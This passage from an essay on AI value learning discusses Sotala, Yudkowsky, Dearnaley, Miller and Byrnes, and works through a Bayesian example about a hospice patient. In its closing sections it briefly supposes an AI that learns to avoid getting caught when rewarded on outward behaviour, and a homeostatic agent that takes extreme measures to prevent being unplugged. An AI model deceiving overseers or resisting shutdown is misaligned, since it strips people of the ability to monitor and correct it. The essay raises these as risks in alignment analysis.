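Sotala asks what form a value takes in the brain. He suggests that values are concepts that group situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the person comes to value these situations for their own sake. Feelings attached to the concepts record how good or bad such situations are. A value learner would therefore need to learn people's concepts and the feelings attached to them, as well as their choices.

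This approach could help a system apply old values to new circumstances. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land, to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, anyone relying on a list of landowners' preferences would have concluded that pilots needed the landowners' permission. Judges could do better by asking why people valued owning land. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's decision to treat the airways as public, and landowners lost little that they cared about.

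Sotala assumes that values develop from rewards and still carry feelings, but not that each value serves a bodily need. He distinguishes wanting something from liking it, since drugs and brain injuries can affect one without the other, and tentatively gives priority to what people like. This helps with an addict who craves a drug he no longer enjoys. It is less helpful for the hospice patient, who may not enjoy an afternoon of pain even if she would be very sorry to have slept through it. She might feel better about the visit as a whole if she stayed lucid, but better from minute to minute if her pain were relieved.

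### Combining the evidence about one patient

Suppose the system considers only two explanations. Either the patient values lucidity more and b and d are both 1, or she values relief more and both are −1. Her choices are equally likely under either explanation, so they leave the system's prior unchanged. A prior that gives great weight to bodily drives might assign a probability of 0.8 to the explanation that she values relief more.

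Now she says that she declines the drug because she wants to be awake for her visitors. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that she would say this if it were true. Let q be the chance that she would say it even if she really wanted relief, perhaps because her family expects her to be brave. By Bayes' theorem:

probability that she values lucidity more = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × q)

| q | Probability that she values lucidity more |
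|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |

Her statement is enough to outweigh a strong prior if patients rarely give this reason insincerely, but it adds nothing if they would nearly always give it. Words can distinguish between explanations that choices alone could not. How far they do so depends on q, which she can't establish just by repeating herself.

The prior matters just as much. Panksepp's list includes care and the distress of separation, both of which would give her a reason to stay awake for her family. If the system gave these drives as much weight as pain, it might start with a probability of 0.5 for each explanation. With q at 0.3, her statement would then raise the probability that lucidity matters more to her to 0.75 instead of 0.43. Anyone who starts from biology therefore still has to decide which drives to include and how strong they are.

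Her stated reason suggests which choices to look at next. If she wants to be awake for her visitors, she should usually accept the drug on days when nobody is coming. If she still refuses, her explanation is probably incomplete. If she accepts, she may still have refused on visiting days because she wanted to look brave in front of her family. It would help to ask her in private and to ask whether she would take the drug if her visitors could never find out.

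Nurses, patients and relatives have written a great deal about dying, so text could provide evidence about q. A model might learn from their accounts how often people privately regret putting on a brave face. But families who write about a death may prefer to remember that a mother stayed awake out of love, and reading more accounts won't correct a bias that most of the accounts share.

Better evidence might also show that both explanations are partly right. She may crave relief whenever the pain is bad and still, on reflection, want to be awake. The sign of d then depends on whether the system counts her craving or her considered judgement as what she values. Further observation cannot settle that choice, because it is about what ought to guide her care.

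### Evolved psychology and the body as targets

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim at humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would agree they wanted if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The proposal gives considered judgement priority over craving. Nobody knows how to calculate this volition, or whether different people's extrapolated wishes would converge.

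In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley instead defines human values as the evolved adaptations that lead people to prefer some outcomes to others. These include what individuals want for themselves and their relatives, as well as compromises, such as a sense of fairness, that allow groups to cooperate. An AI system would study these adaptations scientifically. Dearnaley avoids the gap between "is" and "ought" because his definition makes no claim about what is morally right.

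He thinks that shared human intuitions give only a partial ranking of outcomes. They clearly rule out killing everyone, but they don't determine how to balance individual freedom against the cohesion of a group. Assuming a partial ranking is more realistic than assuming that everyone has an exact ranking of all outcomes. It also means that much of what the pacifist and the volunteer disagree about falls outside the target, so people would have to settle it some other way.

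The proposal goes further than the origin claim because it uses evolved psychology to define what an AI should pursue. If learned values can become partly independent of drives, this definition will omit some of what people care about most. It also includes traits most people would not want in a powerful machine. One reader objected that evolved human psychology contains ambition and the urge to dominate, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replied that his target covers only intuitions that the great majority share. He also argues that fairness applies to all members of a society, and that society now spans the globe. But treating strangers on other continents as members of one's own society is largely a cultural achievement, so his definition seems to depend on culture.

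Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology is still plausible but untested hypotheses. He also recognises that some evolved desires, such as a taste for sugar that leads to diabetes, no longer serve people well. For these cases he returns to something like Yudkowsky's proposal, in which the AI discusses with people what they would want if they knew more. That is reasonable, but it brings back the earlier difficulty in many of the cases where people most need guidance.

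Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who criticised shard theory, thinks that most alignment research pays too much attention to the brain. The body regulates blood pressure, repairs tissue and fights infection without the brain knowing how, and he describes these functions as having implicit values of their own. In the terms used here, they are needs. An AI system that learned only from what people say and choose could easily neglect them. For example, it might overlook an old man's need for water if he is dehydrated but not thirsty.

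Miller's example is a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash but can still influence which injuries its passengers suffer. To protect them, it needs detailed knowledge of human anatomy. He would want his own car to protect his eyes, brain and hands, because he reads, thinks and types for a living, whereas a dancer might care more about her knees. The example is a good argument for teaching AI systems about the body, but the body can't be the whole target. A system that served only the body's needs would force-feed a hunger striker, and even the dancer's knees take priority because of her career or her love of dancing.

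### Building drives into the machine

Developers could try to give an AI drives like those that human values grow from, instead of teaching it what people value. Byrnes studies human social drives partly in the hope that engineers could build something similar into an AI's reward function. The AI would then learn from experience, as a child does, and might come to care about people for their own sake.

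This approach relies on the broad form of the motivation claim. If innate social drives motivate human kindness, a machine without them may only imitate it. Byrnes also worries about rewards that depend only on outward behaviour, because a capable system could learn to avoid getting caught. Human social drives can respond to a person's own thoughts, as when somebody feels guilty about a theft that nobody has discovered.

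The approach could fail even if Byrnes is right about human motivation. Engineers would need to know how these drives work in much more detail than anyone does now, and a small error might produce a machine that enjoys seeing smiling faces instead of caring about the people smiling. Accurate copies of human drives would also cause problems, because people with normal social drives envy their neighbours and persecute outsiders. Engineers could leave envy out, but they don't know whether the remaining drives would still develop into kindness. The machine would also need experiences that shape those drives well, and it would not have a human childhood.

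Designers would also have to combine the drives. Byrnes thinks that a brain deciding between the couch and the gym must somehow weigh its different drives together to reach one decision. Answering a reader who favoured separate reward systems, he noted that a single reward can still make an agent divide its time, for example:

reward = log(eating) + log(social status)

Suppose the agent spends a fraction x of its time on food and the rest on status, and gains each in proportion to the time it spends. The reward then depends on log x + log(1 − x), which is highest when x is one half. Doubling the food the agent gets per hour adds log 2 to the reward whatever x is, so the agent still divides its time equally. If the designer added the two quantities without logarithms, the agent would spend all its time on whichever brought more per hour.

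If the designer multiplied the first term by 3, the agent would spend three quarters of its time on food. So the designer's formula determines how the agent resolves conflicts between its drives, just as a written list of priorities would. An agent with drives to relieve pain and to bring families together would treat the hospice patient according to weights its designer chose before meeting her, unless it also learned how she balances the two.

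Homeostatic agents, such as those Keramati and Gutkin simulated, lose reward when they go past a set point, so they have no incentive to accumulate any one thing without end. That could make an AI system safer than one whose reward keeps rising as it accumulates more. But an agent rewarded only for keeping its battery at 80 percent might still take extreme measures to prevent anyone from ever unplugging it. And if its set points concern only its own condition, it has no incentive to relieve the patient's pain. Designers could add her comfort as another variable, but they would then have to choose a set point for it, and she may prefer a painful afternoon with her family to a comfortable one asleep.
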